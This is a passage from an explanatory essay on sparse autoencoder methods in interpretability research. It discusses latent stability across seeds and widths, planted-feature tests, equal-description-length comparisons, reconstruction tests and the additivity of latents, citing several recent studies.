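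Even this more consistent method found different atoms when the width of the dictionary changed. On one of the vision models, a dictionary with 3,072 atoms had one for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six related atoms, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Choi and colleagues regard these as finer-grained concepts. The six atoms had similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original atom and about 0.5 with one another.

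Merged latents would have almost the same similarities. If each of the six were an equal sum of a general retriever direction and its own perpendicular detail, it would have a similarity of 0.71 with the general direction and 0.50 with each of the other five. The larger dictionary may therefore have absorbed the general concept into the specific ones. Its number of active atoms also rose from about 32 to 128, so width may not be the only cause. But agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee agreement between widths.

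The objective can matter more than the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They compared SAEs on GPT-2 with similar numbers of active latents:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
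| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAE is by far the most reproducible, but an L1 objective reliably favours merging a parent feature with its children, so its runs may agree partly because they share this error. Agreement still helps somewhat to guard against false alarms. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, even though latents could still get high interpretability scores.

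As the training data for the TopK SAE grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Unfinished training is therefore a poor explanation for those that remain, but a training method that gets stuck at a suboptimal solution could still produce them.

Planted data also need a right answer that the search could in principle identify. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 80 features in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 within a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself. The researchers knew all 100 directions, but a sparse code can't generally distinguish 20 directions within one plane. The scatter among those 20 therefore doesn't clearly show that the method is weak, and it doesn't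 clearly show that the question is unanswerable either, because further analysis of the errors partly recovered the 20 directions.

Experiments could also vary the language model. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several models. In a test on three artificial models with 512 planted concepts in common, forcing the models to share latents recovered the concepts exactly as well as training separate SAEs and matching them afterwards. Real models, however, may not share the same concepts, and the shared dictionary imposes some of the agreement between them. That agreement is therefore weaker evidence of common units than agreement between separately trained SAEs would be.

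### A richer dictionary of the same description length

If a model stores some of its units as planes or curves, a dictionary that allows such units should leave less error than one made of single directions. But a more flexible dictionary will usually fit better however the model stores its units, so both dictionaries should use the same number of bits.

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents, with 60 active on each token. Each active latent takes 16 bits to identify and 7 bits for its value, so the code takes 60 × (16 + 7) = 1,380 bits per token. Grouping the same number of directions into blocks of three gives about 21,845 blocks. Each active block takes about 14.4 bits to identify and 21 bits for its three values, so 1,380 bits can encode about 39 blocks. A fair comparison is therefore between 60 latents and 39 blocks. With 60 active blocks, the block dictionary would use about 50 per cent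 more bits than the SAE, and with 20, which keeps the number of active values at 60, it would use about half as many.

If the error shrinks substantially at equal length, single directions were the wrong form and inadequate methods explain part of the failure. If it doesn't, that counts against the particular form the researcher tried. If planes, curves and trees all reduce the error equally, the researcher can't tell from the error which of them the model uses.

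A better search for codes can make a dictionary's units look better than they are. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary of an L1 SAE fixed and searched for a better code for each planted activation, explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89, with slightly fewer latents active. A slower search helped much less on a real Gemma dictionary, so the effect varies a lot. Researchers should therefore use an equally good search for both dictionaries. They should also run the comparison on planted data made entirely of single directions, where the richer dictionary should have no advantage. If it has one, some of its advantage on real activations probably comes only from its flexibility.

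Fel and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they compared blocks and directions in a vision model. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) mentions another candidate, the polynomial SAE, which adds terms for combinations of latents to the reconstruction. It would be a natural choice for a concept like "black" in Othello-GPT, which is a product of two other concepts.

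### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Reconstructions are usually scored by the model's loss on general text, which would hardly change if the dictionary lost one rare concept. A more specific test compares two tasks of similar difficulty, only one of which requires the concept. If the reconstruction harms performance on the task that requires it much more than on the other, it has probably lost something related to the concept.

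The researcher can then add back parts of the error to find what is missing. If a small part along the concept's probe direction restores the behaviour, and one of the same size in another realistic direction does not, the reconstruction had lost the concept's direction. This would be good evidence that the method is inadequate. If no small part of the error restores the behaviour, the concept may depend on something more widely spread.

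A reconstruction can also preserve the model's behaviour when the dictionary has no latent for the concept. For example, the latent for "short" contained the direction for words beginning with S, so a reconstruction could preserve the first letter while the main latent for S was off. The test can therefore show that a reconstruction preserves a concept without showing that the dictionary isolates it.

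In a related experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether the effects of latents are additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them and measured the language model's response each time. They then fitted an additive model, in which each latent has a fixed effect, and calculated how much of the variation in the response it left unexplained.

With two latents, for example, the response might be 0 when neither is present, 1 when only one is, and 3 when both are. The separate effects add up to 2, not 3, so the latents interact. The best additive fit leaves about 5 per cent of the variation unexplained.

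Ma and colleagues compared the SAE's latents with random rotations, which replace the 16 contributions with mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The latents' effects were closer to additive than the rotations' were in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median share left unexplained was 2 per cent for the latents and 12 per cent for the rotations.

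This counts against the view that any set of directions in the same space is as good as another. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and latents from a rival dictionary might do just as well. The experiment also left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so the model could still use whatever the SAE had missed. The experiment therefore tests how the latents combine, but not whether they are sufficient.

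### Changing the model to suit the dictionary

Miller and colleagues made the reconstruction sufficient by changing the model. They worked with Gemma 2 2B in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, while penalising overlap between its directions.
2. They froze those directions and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that the later layers received only the reconstruction.
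3. They adapted the model's attention weights and the rest of the SAE to this arrangement, using mathematical text.

Nothing is left over at that layer, and the overlap penalty didn't reduce the model's accuracy in school mathematics.

One test of interventions used 12 latents for men's first names. Swapping one for another in 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the solutions with the strongest overlap penalty, and in 62.2 per cent without a penalty. In another case, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one related to aquariums led the model to write about "Aquaman", and it still got the right answer.

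Other measures improved less. The share of the original solution's wording that remained after a swap was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one, but weaker penalties gave 0.746 and 0.730. Names are also an easy case, since changing one doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The adaptation could have created these sparse sums, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma used them before. A useful control would impose dictionaries trained from different seeds, and one made of random directions, which barely overlap in a space this large. If the model adapted to all of them with equally small changes, the success would reflect its flexibility more than its original units. If it adapted much more easily to one dictionary, that dictionary would be more likely to resemble the original units.

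Low overlap doesn't guarantee a unique code either. With 20 active latents, the coherence test guarantees uniqueness only if no two directions have a similarity above 1/39, or about 0.026. Miller and colleagues' penalty reduces the total overlap in random samples of 1,024 latents, but it doesn't limit how similar any one pair can be. They present their method as a possible route to identifiable features, which researchers could test by repeating the whole procedure from different seeds and comparing the results.

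### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher adds 1,000 directions to the activations of one layer, and the search recovers 950 of them. The dictionary still leaves 20 per cent of the native variance unexplained at every width the researcher can train. Runs from different random seeds all return the same dictionary.

Suppose the search has also failed to find a particular concept. At a detection rate of 95 per cent, with no false alarms, a miss multiplies the odds of absence by 20. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that the layer had a direction for the concept should now be about 69 per cent sure that it doesn't. This calculation assumes that the concept is typical of the added directions. If it instead resembles the 50 that the search missed, which might all be general concepts lost to absorption, the miss is weaker evidence of absence.

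The error floor needs a further check, because a search can recover a direction without reproducing it accurately. If each recovered direction has a similarity of 0.9 with the true one, and no other latents make up the difference, the reconstruction loses 19 per cent of the variance along each. Including the directions the search misses entirely, the total loss is about 23 per cent. A floor of 20 per cent would therefore be unsurprising even if the layer contained only directions.

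Suppose instead that the dictionary reproduces 94 per cent of the variance the researcher added, but only 80 per cent of the native variance. Then the layer must contain something that the search handles less well than the additions. It could be directions that are rarer, weaker or more entangled than the added ones, or content that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

If repeated runs give the same result, the floor is probably not due to bad luck in training. It could still be a systematic error, since an objective that favors atoms for combinations such as red triangles and blue squares could return the same combinations every time. The researcher would have to change the width and the objective before concluding that the dictionary reflects the model rather than the settings.

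If the dictionary passes those checks, the layer probably has no direction for a missing concept that resembles the additions. It is also reasonable to conclude that sparse sums of directions like the added ones don't fully describe the layer. Neither conclusion extends to the whole model, because a primitive could be spread over several layers or take the form of a curve. These conclusions also don't show that the recovered atoms are basic.

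The next step would be to try planes and curves at equal description length. If one removed the floor and its reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour, the earlier search would have failed because it assumed the wrong form. If several removed it equally well, the researcher would need another criterion to choose between them. If none did, the case for absence would be stronger, but only for the forms tried.
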